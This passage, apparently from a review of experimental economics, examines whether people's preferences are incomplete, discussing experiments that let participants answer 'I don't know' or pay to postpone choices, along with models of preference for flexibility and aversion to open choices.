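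In both of the first two rows, the hidden sum makes no difference to the ranking, yet 3 percent of people said "I don't know", about the same rate as in the main experiment. This is a rough estimate of how often people give that answer for no good reason. The symbols may have confused some of them. When participants in the main experiment compared a gamble with itself and could see every payoff, fewer than 1 percent said "I don't know".

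### Whether people distinguish "I don't know" from "exactly the same"

Participants reported more ties than incomparable pairs, although in theory exact ties should be rarer. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore looked for evidence that people treated the two answers differently.

When participants compared A or B with itself, 93 percent said that the two gambles were exactly the same. This shows that people understood the answer "exactly the same" in the one case where it is obviously correct, but not what they meant when they gave it for two different gambles.

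The distance between the gambles is better evidence. Each gamble can be plotted as a point with its two payoffs as coordinates. On average, the gambles that participants called equal to A were 4.7 units from it, and those they could not rank against it were 6.3 units away. For B, the average distances were 6.0 and 9.2. Similarly, Deparis and colleagues found that people reported more incomparability between two flats when each had a larger advantage over the other.

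Nielsen and Rigotti think models of incomplete preferences should explain this pattern, and Bewley's model explains part of it. In his diagram, the wedges of incomparable gambles are narrow near A and widen with distance, so they should contain more of the distant gambles. The model does not explain why reported ties were closer to A, since a line of exact ties can run across the whole graph. Perhaps people sometimes say "exactly the same" when two gambles are so similar that the difference isn't worth thinking about.

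Response times add little information. Participants took 8.8 seconds on average to state a strict preference, 9.7 to report a tie and 10.5 to say "I don't know", but neither of the slower times differed significantly from the time for a strict preference. In the forced-choice round, they spent almost the same time on pairs they had been unable to rank (7.7 seconds) as on pairs they had ranked (7.6 seconds). Burone and Decancq found that "Don't know" answers went with longer response times in a survey that asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. In that survey, 26 percent of respondents gave this answer at least once. A slow response may show that a comparison is difficult, but not the reason for the difficulty.

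At the end of the experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to choose reasons for their answers from a list. Of those who had answered "I don't know", 75 percent said they did not know which gamble they preferred, and 17 percent said they did not know how to compare the gambles. Of those who had never given that answer, 91 percent said they always preferred one gamble. Only about 1 percent said they did not know what would happen if they answered "I don't know", and even fewer said they distrusted the procedure.

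Two checks use dominance, where one gamble pays more than another whatever the word is. Suppose a participant cannot rank gamble B against gamble A. Whether her tastes or her beliefs are imprecise, she cannot prefer A to a gamble that dominates B, because she would then prefer A to B as well. Nor can she prefer a gamble that B dominates to A. Of the strict preferences participants stated in these comparisons, 87 percent went in the predicted direction for the better gambles and 82 percent for the worse ones. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, since people usually prefer gambles that pay more. When participants had reported a tie between A and B, the figures were 90 and 81 percent, so the checks do not separate incomparability from indifference.

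The second check used pairs in which one gamble paid more than the other in both cases. Participants preferred the better gamble 89 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign of honest answers, and it suggests that most people were paying attention. But people also got 11 percent of the easiest questions wrong, several times the rate at which they said "I don't know" overall. With this much error, a few "I don't know" answers from one person are weak evidence about her preferences.

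### Imprecise tastes or imprecise beliefs

As intended, the word-of-the-day event made people unsure of the odds. Most estimates of the chance of a verb were close to one third, with another group around one half. About 47 percent of participants were unsure of their estimate, and the ranges they gave were 19 percentage points wide on average. Of these people, 43 percent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure, and the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. It should have been much larger if imprecise beliefs were the main cause of incomparability. Among people who were unsure, those with wider ranges were no more likely to say "I don't know".

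Nielsen and Rigotti then tried to remove the uncertainty about the odds. They told half of about 300 new participants that the chance of a verb was one third and the other half that it was one half. They decided the outcome by drawing at random from a few cards marked "verb" or "not a verb". Only 11 percent of these participants were unsure of the odds, but 37 percent still said "I don't know" at least once, almost the same as the 39 percent in the main experiment.

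They also compared people who had similar estimates but differed in how sure they were. Among those who put the chance of a verb near one third, people who were unsure said "I don't know" in 2.9 percent of comparisons, and people who knew the odds did so in 3.1 percent. Among those who put it near one half, the figures were 3.0 and 2.0 percent, a statistically significant difference. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that incomparability in their experiment comes more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs.

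The ranges that people gave count even more strongly against Bewley's model as a description of these participants. Under Bewley's unanimity rule, a person who cares only about expected dollars and whose estimates run from 24 to 43 percent, a range of average width centered near one third, would be unable to rank 25 of the 48 pairs of different gambles. The people who were unsure and put the chance near one third said "I don't know" for 3 percent of these pairs. Most must have decided in some other way, perhaps by using a single best guess or Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule.

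*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that people use such methods. In the experiment, 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different event. One event had a known chance of one third, and the chances of the other two were unknown. People's choices were as consistent with maximizing a utility function as choices in an otherwise identical experiment with known odds. If unknown odds had left people unable to rank their options, and they had then chosen haphazardly, their choices should have been less consistent. A person who always used the same best guess or the same worst-case rule would have remained consistent. Dembo and colleagues also found more scope for worst-case types of models to explain choices when the odds were unknown.

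The positive case for imprecise tastes is weaker, because Nielsen and Rigotti infer them by elimination and did not ask people how sure they were of their attitude to risk. Imprecise tastes would lead people to say "I don't know" equally often with known and unknown odds, but so would a constant rate of inattention. Karni and Vierø have proposed incentive-compatible ways to measure the incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes separately. Nielsen and Rigotti knew of no experiment that had validated such methods for beliefs, and their own experiment was already complicated, so they asked for ranges of beliefs without rewarding the answers.

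Other experiments suggest that imprecise beliefs can cause incomparability by themselves. Halevy and colleagues had people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Both bets offered the same prize, so everyone would want to bet on the larger shape, and imprecise tastes could not make the choice difficult. People's choices still often conflicted with a broad class of complete preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found that about half of their participants behaved as a version of Bewley's model predicts. Neither result contradicts Nielsen and Rigotti, whose gambles also required people to weigh a higher payoff in one event against a lower payoff in the other.

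### The same questions with a forced choice

Everyone took both rounds, so Nielsen and Rigotti could compare each person's forced choices with what they had said when they were free not to choose. When people had stated a strict preference in the free-choice round, they made the same choice in the forced-choice round 86 percent of the time and reversed it 14 percent.

Forced choices were also less transitive. A participant who prefers a third gamble to A, and A to B, should also prefer the third gamble to B. Choices in the forced-choice round broke this rule 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent for strict preferences in the free-choice round. Including violations that involve reported ties raises the free-choice figure to 3.3 percent, which is still significantly lower than 4.0. Costa-Gomes and colleagues similarly found that people's active choices among consumer goods were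 generally more consistent when they weren't forced to choose.

Some of the difference probably arose because forced choice makes people answer questions they would otherwise have left open. In the forced-choice round, 29 percent of the transitivity violations involved a pair that the person had called tied or said she couldn't rank, compared with 22 percent of the transitive choices. But the other 71 percent of the violations involved pairs that the person had said she could rank.

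Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that many of these people had incomplete preferences without knowing it. More people reversed a strict preference on the pairs where more people said "I don't know." Across the 24 gambles compared with A, the correlation between the two rates was 0.83, and for B it was 0.80. They describe the reversals as incomparability that people reveal indirectly. Counting everyone who reversed at least one preference raises the share of people with incomplete preferences from 39 to 98 percent.

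We learn little from the 98 percent figure, because almost any amount of error would produce it. A typical participant stated about 45 strict preferences. If she had an independent 14 percent chance of reversing each one, her chance of reversing none would be about one in a thousand. Nielsen and Rigotti also note that 94 percent of the people who said "I don't know" reversed a preference, and they cite this as evidence that reversals do not come only from people who distrusted the procedure. We learn little from this figure for the same reason.

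The correlations are more informative because they show that different people have trouble with the same pairs, which purely random clicking would not produce. But people with complete preferences might also make more mistakes when two gambles are close in value, and say "I don't know" about those pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot distinguish hidden incomparability from ordinary randomness in choice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that such randomness often appears when people face the same risky decision repeatedly.

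### How far the payment rule can be trusted

Nielsen and Rigotti do not claim to have proved that their method is incentive compatible, and Halevy and colleagues criticize the method for this. They also object that some people with complete preferences would rather have a coin flip between two gambles than either gamble for certain, and that no answer lets them say so. Such a person has no special reason to answer "I don't know", because that answer does not earn her a coin flip. But none of the other three answers describes her preference accurately either, so she might choose "I don't know" as the closest.

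Nielsen and Rigotti reply with an empirical argument that the method is "behaviorally incentive compatible", meaning that people answer truthfully in practice even if theory does not guarantee it. Participants mostly made the same choices under ordinary payment, preferred the better gamble when one was plainly better, and recognized identical gambles. They also said "I don't know" more often when they had less information. The two payment procedures created different incentives but produced almost the same answers, with "I don't know" making up 2.6 percent of answers under the first and 2.7 percent under the second.

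These checks make deliberate manipulation unlikely, but they are less convincing as evidence that payment improved the answers. Most participants knew almost nothing about how either procedure worked, so they could hardly have responded to the differences between them. They might have given the same answers without payment. An unpaid group would have tested this, but Nielsen and Rigotti do not report one. Their participants did at least have a reason to believe that careful answers would earn them more money, unlike those who reported unsure ranges to Cubitt and colleagues.

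Explaining the procedure fully may change what people say. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 166 people a description of the second procedure, including links to Wikipedia pages on the statistical method. In this group, 31 percent ever said "I don't know", compared with 41 percent of those who were not required to read the description, though the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. People who did give that answer gave it equally often in both groups. Nielsen and Rigotti think the details confused or scared some people, since it is hard to believe that participants worked out how to exploit the estimation. They may well be right, in which case the share of people who appear to have incomplete preferences depends partly on how much the researchers explain.

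The method also records only the doubts that people know they have. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that some participants may have incomplete preferences but use rules of thumb to make simple choices about money. For example, a person who always takes the gamble with the higher minimum payoff will rank almost every pair and never need to say "I don't know". No payment for truthful answers would reveal whether this rule expresses her preferences or just saves her from working them out.

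## Paying to keep a choice open until a second session

When experimenters ask people whether they can rank two options, the answers depend on how people understand the question and how willing they are to admit doubt. Experimenters can also get evidence from what people do, by charging them to postpone the choice. Someone who pays to postpone must expect to gain something by waiting. Danan proposed that this person cannot yet rank the options and hopes to be able to later.

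Psychologists studied postponement before economists connected it to incomplete preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote a story about the economist Thomas Schelling from *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993). A bookshop offered him two attractive encyclopedias, but he found it hard to choose between them and went home with neither. If the shop had stocked only one, he would gladly have bought it.

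Suppose each encyclopedia has a fixed value to Schelling, and he buys whenever the best one on offer is worth more to him than leaving the shop. A second encyclopedia can raise the value of the best one but cannot lower it, so it should never make him postpone a purchase he would otherwise have made. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) proposed instead that people defer a decision or look for more options more often when the available options are in conflict. They studied both people who could pay to prolong a search and people who could delay without paying. In several studies, enlarging or improving the set of options made people more likely to defer, search further or accept a default.

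These findings do not establish incomparability. A shopper who sees two good encyclopedias may reasonably infer that other shops have good ones too, so she may have reason to keep looking even if she can rank the two. Researchers who re-examined the effect some thirty years later concluded that showing a robust link between conflict and deferral would take further work. A cleaner test must keep the options the same during the delay, so that waiting only postpones the choice between them.

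### Danan's assumption

Write {x} for a commitment to x, and {x, y} for an arrangement that leaves both options open until later. Danan calls his assumption, that a person strictly prefers to postpone exactly when she can't rank the options, "reflecting-then-acting":

x ⋈ y if and only if {x, y} ≻ {x} and {x, y} ≻ {y}

The idea is that someone who prefers x to y will still prefer it next week, so keeping y available is worth nothing to her. Someone who is indifferent also gains nothing by waiting, because either option will do. Only someone who can't rank the two can benefit from more time to think.

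The "if and only if" makes two claims about people, and either could be false while the other is true. To read a postponement as incomparability, the experimenter has to assume that nobody who can rank x and y would strictly prefer to wait. To read a commitment as a sign that the person can rank them, the experimenter has to assume that everyone who cannot rank them would prefer to wait.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the experiment built on this idea reveals "true indecisiveness" only if one already accepts the link between incomplete preferences and wanting to keep options open. This is correct, but an assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. The woman described earlier who falls back on a probability of 0.4 makes the same forced choices as a woman who is sure of 0.4, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to assume that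 they differ in some other behavior.

### The two-session experiment

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004), in *Are preferences incomplete?*, made the choices as simple as they could. On one side was a sure gain, and on the other a lottery with two equally likely gains. They recruited participants for two sessions a week apart. In the first session, participants dealt with a series of such pairs, and for each pair there were three possible arrangements:

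- commit now to the lottery, with a small bonus added to both of its prizes;
- commit now to the sure gain, with the same bonus added;
- keep both open until the second session, with no bonus.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a pair as incomparable for a participant if she chose the third arrangement over both of the others. A week later, they drew one pair at random for each participant. If she had committed to an option, she received it and could not switch. If she had postponed, she now chose between the lottery and the sure gain, and received her choice.

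Postponing the choice means giving up a small bonus, which separates doubt from indifference. Bouacida (2021) points out in *Identifying Choice Correspondences* that an indifferent person in such an experiment does best to pick one option. That person's choices look the same as those of someone with a strict preference, so the design cannot measure how common indifference is.

Everyone received their reward in the second session, whether they had committed or postponed, so committing did not get them the money sooner and postponing did not require an extra trip.

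Danan and Ziegelmeyer varied the sure amounts offered against each lottery, using a bracketing procedure to narrow down the amounts at which a participant's answer changed. This gave them a measure of incompleteness for each participant and lottery. Of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory, two-thirds had a measure above zero. The average was about 17 percent, significantly more than 10 percent. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found no significant relationship between how risky a lottery was and how easily people could compare it with sure amounts. In the 2006 version, they again concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete, and added that the usual finding of risk aversion still holds when one allows for incompleteness.

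The comparison with 10 percent is more useful than one with zero. A range of doubtful amounts can't have a negative width, so a few careless postponements will push the average above zero even if everyone's preferences are complete. Pushing it above 10 percent would take a lot of carelessness. If the 17 percent is a share of the gap between the lottery's two prizes, the obvious scale for such a lottery, it is smaller than the 25 to 27 percent that Cubitt and colleagues found from unpaid answers in one series of lotteries. We would expect people to report less doubt when they have to pay for each doubtful answer.

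The two-thirds figure is less reliable because it leaves out participants whose choices did not fit the theory. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have found the options hard to compare and reacted in ways the theory does not allow, such as committing to one option at random. The share of all participants with incomplete preferences could therefore be higher or lower than two-thirds.

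The random draw also gives people a practical reason to postpone. With 40 pairs, someone who decides every pair now has to think about 40 choices, while someone who postpones all the difficult ones will have to think about at most one of them later. The bonus does little to discourage this, since €0.20 on one pair in 40 is worth half a cent on average. A participant whose preferences are complete but take effort to work out might give up half a cent to avoid the work. She would postpone the pairs that are hardest to compare, as an undecided participant would.

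### How the bonus shrinks the range

In a hypothetical example, a lottery pays €0 or €20 with equal chances, and a person is drawn to two ways of valuing money. Under linear utility, the lottery is as good as its expected value, a sure €10. Under square-root utility, it is as good as a sure €5, because its expected utility is half of √20, which equals √5. She therefore can't rank the lottery against any sure sum between €5 and €10.

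With a bonus of €0.20 for committing now, the lottery pays €0.20 or €20.20, which is worth €10.20 under linear utility and about €6.10 under square-root utility. If the sure sum is below €6.10, committing to the lottery is better on both valuations than anything she could choose next week, so she has no reason to wait. If the sure sum is above €9.80, committing to the money gives her more than €10, which is also better than anything she could get by waiting. She has a reason to postpone only if the sure sum is between about €6.10 and €9.80. The bonus shrinks the range from €5 to €3.70, so the experimenter misses about a quarter of the original range.

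Most of the loss occurs at the lower end, where the range shrinks by €1.10 even though the bonus is only €0.20. Square-root utility rises steeply near zero, so raising a prize from nothing to €0.20 adds a lot of utility. With prizes of €10 and €30, the range runs from €18.66 to €20, and the same bonus cuts only about €0.20 from each end. That still removes almost a third of the range, because it was narrow to begin with. When the bonus cuts its own amount from each end, any range narrower than twice the bonus disappears, and the person appears to have complete preferences.

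Even inside the range that remains, her postponement does not follow from the way models of incomplete preference compare options. Take a sure sum of €7.50:

| Arrangement | Worth under linear utility | Worth under square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the lottery with the bonus | €10.20 | €6.10 |
| Commit to the money with the bonus | €7.70 | €7.70 |
| Postpone, then take whichever is better | €10.00 | €7.50 |

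Without the bonus, postponing would be at least as good as either commitment on both valuations and better on one, so the unanimity rule would favor it, provided she expects to settle on one valuation by next week. With the bonus, committing to the lottery is €0.20 better than postponing under linear utility, and committing to the money is €0.20 better under square-root utility, so the rule no longer ranks postponing above either commitment. She may still postpone, since it never costs her more than €0.20 compared with the best commitment, whereas committing to the wrong option could cost her more than a euro. But she would then be weighing possible losses against each other, which the unanimity rule does not do. Postponing must have a cost for the experiment to rule out indifference, but that cost makes it necessary to assume something about how undecided people act.

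The illustration also makes the finding about riskiness harder to explain. If people are unsure only of how much risk they can bear, they should find riskier lotteries harder to compare with sure sums. For the woman in the example, the range of incomparable sums is 25 percent of the gap between the prizes when the lottery pays €0 or €20, but only 7 percent (€9.33 to €10) when it pays €5 or €15. Danan reports that the measure of indecisiveness was stable across the lotteries in the experiment. Those lotteries may have differed too little in riskiness to show the effect, or people may have postponed for reasons unrelated to their attitude to risk.

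Her range does show that someone can be risk averse even if her preferences are incomplete. Every sum that she can't rank against the lottery is below its expected value of €10. However she makes up her mind, she will value the lottery at no more than €10, so she won't turn out to like risk. If the range had run from €8 to €12, we could not have called her risk averse.

A planned study penalizes deferral differently, by preventing participants who defer from choosing either option for certain. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment with 117 participants, who go through lists of choices between lotteries with prizes of $30, $10 and $2. The chance of the highest prize rises from row to row, and participants can defer any row. If the researchers draw a deferred row for payment, the participant has to choose her probability of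 receiving each lottery, and neither probability can be zero. Feldman and Zhou want to use the deferred rows to estimate a range of utility functions for each person, and to see whether the range changes when they present the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. The registry entry, from October 2022, lists no results.

A participant who clearly prefers one lottery loses by deferring in this design, because she can then never be certain of receiving it. She loses less the closer to certainty the rules let her go, and almost nothing if she can choose a 99 percent chance of her favorite. As with the lists of sure amounts, indifference can explain at most one deferred row. However, people who defer must end up with a mixture, so they have no open choice to come back to. Those who like to leave things to chance, some of whom would even pay for a coin toss, may therefore be more likely to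 defer, and those who only wanted time to think may be less likely to.

### Complete preferences and uncertain tastes

The most serious objection to Danan's assumption is that a person with complete preferences may also pay to wait. Suppose a woman can rank everything on offer today but expects her tastes to change. She is offered the lottery or a sure €7. She thinks the lottery will be worth either €10 or €5 to her next week, with equal chances, depending perhaps on whether an unexpected bill arrives. She ranks her options today by what they will be worth to her on average.

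Committing to the lottery is worth €7.50 to her, and committing to the money is worth €7. If she waits, she will take the lottery if it turns out to be worth €10 and the money if the lottery turns out to be worth only €5. Waiting is therefore worth €8.50, the average of €10 and €7. She would pay up to €1 to keep the choice open, even though she can easily rank the lottery above the money.

Neither the bonus nor the range of sums over which she postpones distinguishes her from the undecided woman. Suppose her two possible tastes for next week are the linear and square-root utilities from the earlier illustration. With a bonus of €0.20, she will postpone whenever the sure sum is between about €6.30 and €9.60. The undecided woman had reason to postpone between €6.10 and €9.80. An experimenter who saw both sets of choices would conclude that both women's preferences were incomplete to nearly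 the same extent.

Economists call this motive preference for flexibility. David Kreps gave it its standard form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered a person who ranks menus now and will choose an option from her menu later. Two of his conditions matter most. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller menu that it contains. And if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding the same options after the menu has grown in other ways brings no benefit either. A person whose ranking of menus is complete, transitive and meets these conditions acts as if she did not know her future tastes and valued each menu A as follows:

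V(A) = Σₛ πₛ · max u(x, s), where the maximum is over the options x in A

Each s is a possible state of her tastes, πₛ is its weight, and u(x, s) is the value of x in that state. (The weights can be folded into the utilities, so choices between menus alone do not reveal how likely she thinks each state is.) For a menu with one option, the formula gives that option's average value. For a larger menu, she picks the best option in each state before averaging. The figures of €7.50, €7 and €8.50 all come from this formula.

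V gives every menu a single number, including menus with only one option, so Kreps's person can rank any two options. She can still strictly prefer {x, y} to both {x} and {y}. Such preferences contradict the half of Danan's assumption that experimenters rely on when they interpret postponement as a sign of incomparability. Danan presents his assumption as a link between the theory of incomplete preferences and the traditional view that people value flexibility because they are uncertain of their tastes.

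Defending the assumption by equating incomparability with uncertainty about one's tastes would overlook a difference in what the two women in the examples can say and do today. The woman who attaches probabilities to her possible tastes ranks the lottery above a sure €7, and she would switch to the money if it rose to €7.60. The other woman can't rank either amount against the lottery. A theory of incomplete preferences applies only to her, and the experiment was supposed to tell us whether people like her exist.

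An experimenter can make changes of taste less likely, for instance by shortening the delay. The simple lotteries already help somewhat, because participants can't learn anything during the week about a lottery whose odds and prizes are fully known. But they can still learn about themselves, and a delay long enough for someone to make up her mind is also long enough for her circumstances to change. Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who charged people for putting off choices from menus of up to five headsets, acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

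People may also pay to wait when waiting is of no use. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones. In one experiment they did so although deferring cost money and had no material benefit, and in another although it gave them no extra flexibility. The effect did not depend on whether the options were in conflict, and it disappeared only when one option was clearly dominant. Someone who postponed a choice between a lottery and a sure sum purely because it felt important would do so for almost every sum between the lottery's two prizes, since none of those sums dominates the lottery or is dominated by it. An undecided person would postpone only for the sums she had doubts about, so experimenters can look for this difference.

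### When in doubt, don't commit

Because of the bonus, Danan and Ziegelmeyer need to assume something about how undecided people act. In *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017) study one such assumption, a rule they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They ask what else must be true of a person who follows it.

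Pejsachowicz and Toussaert model a person with two rankings of menus. The first contains only the comparisons she is sure of, so it may be incomplete. The second describes what she chooses, and is complete because she always has to choose something. When the first ranking compares two menus, the second ranks them the same way. When it doesn't, she follows the rule of leaving her options open. An outsider sees only the second ranking, and they work out when it could have arisen from an incomplete first ranking and this rule.

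They keep two standard assumptions, independence and continuity, which correspond to the conditions on lotteries described earlier. They prove that, under these assumptions, a person who is unsure of even one comparison must prefer flexibility everywhere. Her choices can never treat a menu as worse than a smaller one it contains, even when the menus have nothing to do with her doubts. Independence matters because it ties the ranking of two menus to the ranking of their mixtures with other menus, so a doubt about one pair affects other pairs.

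Some familiar behavior conflicts with this conclusion. A person on a diet may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake, because she expects the cake to tempt her. Suppose she also can't decide between two holidays and follows the cautious rule. The theorem then implies that she likes larger menus in general, which her choice of restaurant contradicts. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert describe this as a fundamental tension between preferences for self-control and the tendency to defer choices out of indecision.

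It is easy to imagine someone who avoids cake and dithers over holidays, and at least one of the assumptions must fail for her. She might violate independence, or she might follow the cautious rule only for some decisions. The second possibility is more worrying for experiments on postponement, because if undecided people only sometimes leave their options open, the number of postponements understates incomparability by an unknown amount. Kreps's model avoids this difficulty because it contains no doubt in this sense, but it also rules out the preference for the salad restaurant.

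### Paying to avoid the choice

Some undecided people may do the opposite of what the cautious rule prescribes and pay to have the choice taken away from them. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, 2012) models such a person. She doesn't know what her future preferences will be, and she expects to still be unsure when she has to choose. She dislikes having to choose between options that she can't rank with certainty. When she evaluates a menu, she ignores any option that would be worse than another under all her possible preferences.

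Such a person prefers menus with fewer undominated options. In the formula that Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper derive, she fears that whenever she is undecided she will pick the option that turns out to be the worst of the undominated ones. Where Kreps's person takes the best option in each state, she expects to end up with the worst. Applied to the lottery worth €10 or €5 and the sure €7, with equal weights on the two states, the two formulas give these values:

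| Menu | Expects to choose well (Kreps) | Fears choosing badly |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery only | €7.50 | €7.50 |
| Sure €7 only | €7.00 | €7.00 |
| Both, choice left open | €8.50 | €6.00 |

The €6 is the average of the €7 she fears she will take when the lottery is worth €10 and the €5 she fears she will get when the lottery is worth less than the money. Both women face the same uncertainty about the lottery's value. One would pay up to €1 to keep the choice open and the other would pay up to €1.50 to get rid of it, only because the first expects to know which option she prefers when the time comes and the second does not.

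Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, start from a similar idea but do not assume a hidden ranking to discover. Most models of flexibility assume that a person is uncertain for now and expects her doubts to clear up, but in theirs she knows that two options are incomparable for her and will remain so. She then has nothing to gain from waiting, and an open choice between the two may distress her. They mention the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to decide which of her two children will live. She would very likely have preferred not to have the choice, and more time would not have helped her.

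For two incomparable options x and y, their model gives {x} ≻ {x, y} and {y} ≻ {x, y}, the reverse of Danan's assumption. The model also distinguishes this aversion from temptation and from fear of regret. Someone averse to incomparability would pay to remove either option from her menu, whereas someone who finds y tempting but thinks x is better for her would pay to remove only y.

Arlegi and colleagues distinguish two forms of the aversion. In the intrinsic form, any incomparable pair makes a menu worse. In the instrumental form, a pair makes it worse only if the person might actually choose one of the two options. Their example is a vegetarian whose menu offers a vegetarian meal and chicken. Adding turkey doesn't bother her, even if she can't rank it against chicken, because she will eat neither, but adding a second vegetarian meal that she can't compare with the first does. A diner who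 is merely in the mood for vegetables might find the turkey an unwelcome complication, as the intrinsic form implies. The two forms make the same predictions when a menu has only two options, as in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, so experimenters would need menus of at least three options to separate them.

In that experiment, a person with either form of aversion would always commit and collect the bonus. Her measure of incompleteness would be zero, so she would count among the third of participants whose preferences seem complete. That group would also include people whose range of doubt was so narrow that the bonus was enough to make them commit. The two-thirds with a positive measure may include people like those Kreps describes, who can rank their options. These errors work in opposite directions, so the two-thirds figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of these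 participants who had incomplete preferences.

A small change to the design would detect the aversion. The experimenter could attach the bonus to the open menu instead of the commitments, offering a choice between {x} and {x, y} plus a bonus, and then between {y} and {x, y} plus a bonus. Someone who turns down the bonus both times is paying to avoid choosing between x and y. She might still have another reason, such as wanting to save the effort of deciding, which also leads people with complete preferences to favor smaller menus.

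Whether undecided people pay to wait or pay to commit may depend on why they are undecided. The economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness "tentative" when a person lacks information that might settle the matter, and "assertive" when it comes from a conflict of values that will stay unresolved. Arlegi and colleagues use this distinction to show how one person can value flexibility in some choices and avoid open choices in others, in contrast to the impossibility result of Pejsachowicz and Toussaert. People who expect to resolve their doubts will want to wait, while those who know they never will may prefer to choose now. If this is right, experiments on postponement detect mostly tentative incompleteness and miss the cases that best fit the theory of incomplete preferences, in which no amount of reflection would produce a ranking.

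Some experimental evidence suggests that one person can hold both attitudes. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, tested for four attitudes to menus: preference for flexibility, aversion to choice, neutrality (a menu is worth as much as its best option) and betweenness (a menu is worth something between its parts). Earlier experiments had mostly looked for one attitude per person. Arlegi and colleagues expected a participant's attitude to vary with whether the menu contained incomparable options and when she could resolve the incomparability. They found that people's attitudes varied between menus and depended on how they ranked the options in each. They also found some evidence that people use rules of thumb to judge a menu as a whole, without working out what they would choose from it. Someone who does this may pay to keep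 two options open simply because a menu with two options seems better than a menu with one.

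## Paying a fee to put off choosing from a menu

Danan and Ziegelmeyer asked people to choose between menus, such as one that committed them to a single option and one that left two options open. Few people think about their choices this way outside a laboratory. A shopper usually just buys something or leaves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues based their experiments on this simpler decision. Participants saw a menu of goods and could either choose one or click "I'm not choosing now", which might cost them a small fee later.

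The researchers also wanted to test Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 remark that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". If Luce and Raiffa were right, people who can postpone the hard choices should contradict themselves less in the choices they do make.

### Five headsets and 26 menus

The researchers picked five headsets that sold at similar prices and were hard to compare. Some were basic but came from well-known brands, others had better features but less familiar names, and only one was wireless. Five headsets make 26 menus of two or more: ten pairs, ten triples, five menus of four and one of all five. Participants at the University of St Andrews went through all 26, reading descriptions taken from an online shop, and could not go back to an earlier menu. One group had to choose a headset from every menu (forced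 choice). The other group could instead click "I'm not choosing now" (free choice).

The researchers then drew one of the earlier menus at random for each participant, reminded her what she had done the first time, and asked her to choose from it again, this time without the option to postpone. One participant in four won the headset she chose at this point, along with a sum of money. The researchers reduced that sum if she had postponed the first time or had switched from one headset to another. The other participants received the full sum and no headset, even if they had postponed or switched.

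The researchers ran the experiment twice, on different terms.

| | First experiment (2013–14) | Second experiment (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | £7 | £8 |
| Fee for postponing | £1 | £0.50 |
| Fee for reversing a choice | £4 | £6 |
| Menus | 26, plus 5 with a single headset | 26 |
| Before the final choice | People could try the headsets | People learned nothing new |
| Participants analysed | 75 forced, 86 free | 53 forced, 68 free |

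The fees resemble the terms of a shop with a strict returns policy, where waiting costs something but changing a purchase costs more.

The chance to try the headsets makes the first experiment harder to interpret. Someone who postponed could listen to a song on each headset before choosing, so she may have paid £1 for information, which a person with complete preferences might also do. Costa-Gomes and colleagues did not intend the fee as a price for information, but they point out that a lack of information is one reason people can't compare things. In the second experiment, a person who postponed came back to the same descriptions a little later, so she could gain from thinking but not from learning anything new about the headsets.

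Comparing the two experiments can't show how much the information from trying the headsets mattered. If people had postponed mainly to try them, they should have postponed less in the second experiment. They postponed 4.8 menus on average, compared with 3.8 in the first, but the difference was not significant. The fee for postponing was also half as large in the second experiment and the fee for reversing was higher, and both changes made postponing more attractive.

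Across the two experiments, 35 percent of free choosers postponed at least once, and the group as a whole postponed about one menu in six. Those who ever postponed did so for nearly half of their menus on average, and eight people postponed all of their menus or all but one or two. A similar share of participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so for only about 7 percent of their comparisons. Headsets may be harder to compare than simple gambles, or people may click "I'm not choosing now" for reasons that would not lead them to say "I don't know".

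### Measuring how far people contradict themselves

Costa-Gomes and colleagues used two standard axioms to compare the two groups. Here, x R y means that a person chose x from some menu that also contained y.

- Weak axiom of revealed preference: if x R y, then y R x never holds.
- Strong axiom of revealed preference: if a chain of choices leads from x to y (x R a, a R b, and so on up to y), then y R x never holds.

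A person who picks x from {w, x, y} and y from {x, y, z} violates the weak axiom. A person who picks x from {x, y, z}, y from {v, y, z} and v from {v, x} violates only the strong one. She chooses x over y, y over v and v over x, which is a cycle, but she never reverses her choice between the same two items.

For someone who chooses from all 26 menus, the weak and strong axioms are equivalent. If she picks x over y, y over z and z over x in pairs, she violates the strong axiom. Whatever she then picks from {x, y, z} will contradict one of those choices, so she violates the weak axiom too. Someone who is allowed to postpone could avoid violating the weak axiom by not choosing from {x, y, z}, but in these experiments everyone who violated the strong axiom also violated the weak one.

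The axioms ignore postponements. Someone who postpones every menu satisfies both of them perfectly, because she makes no choices that could conflict.

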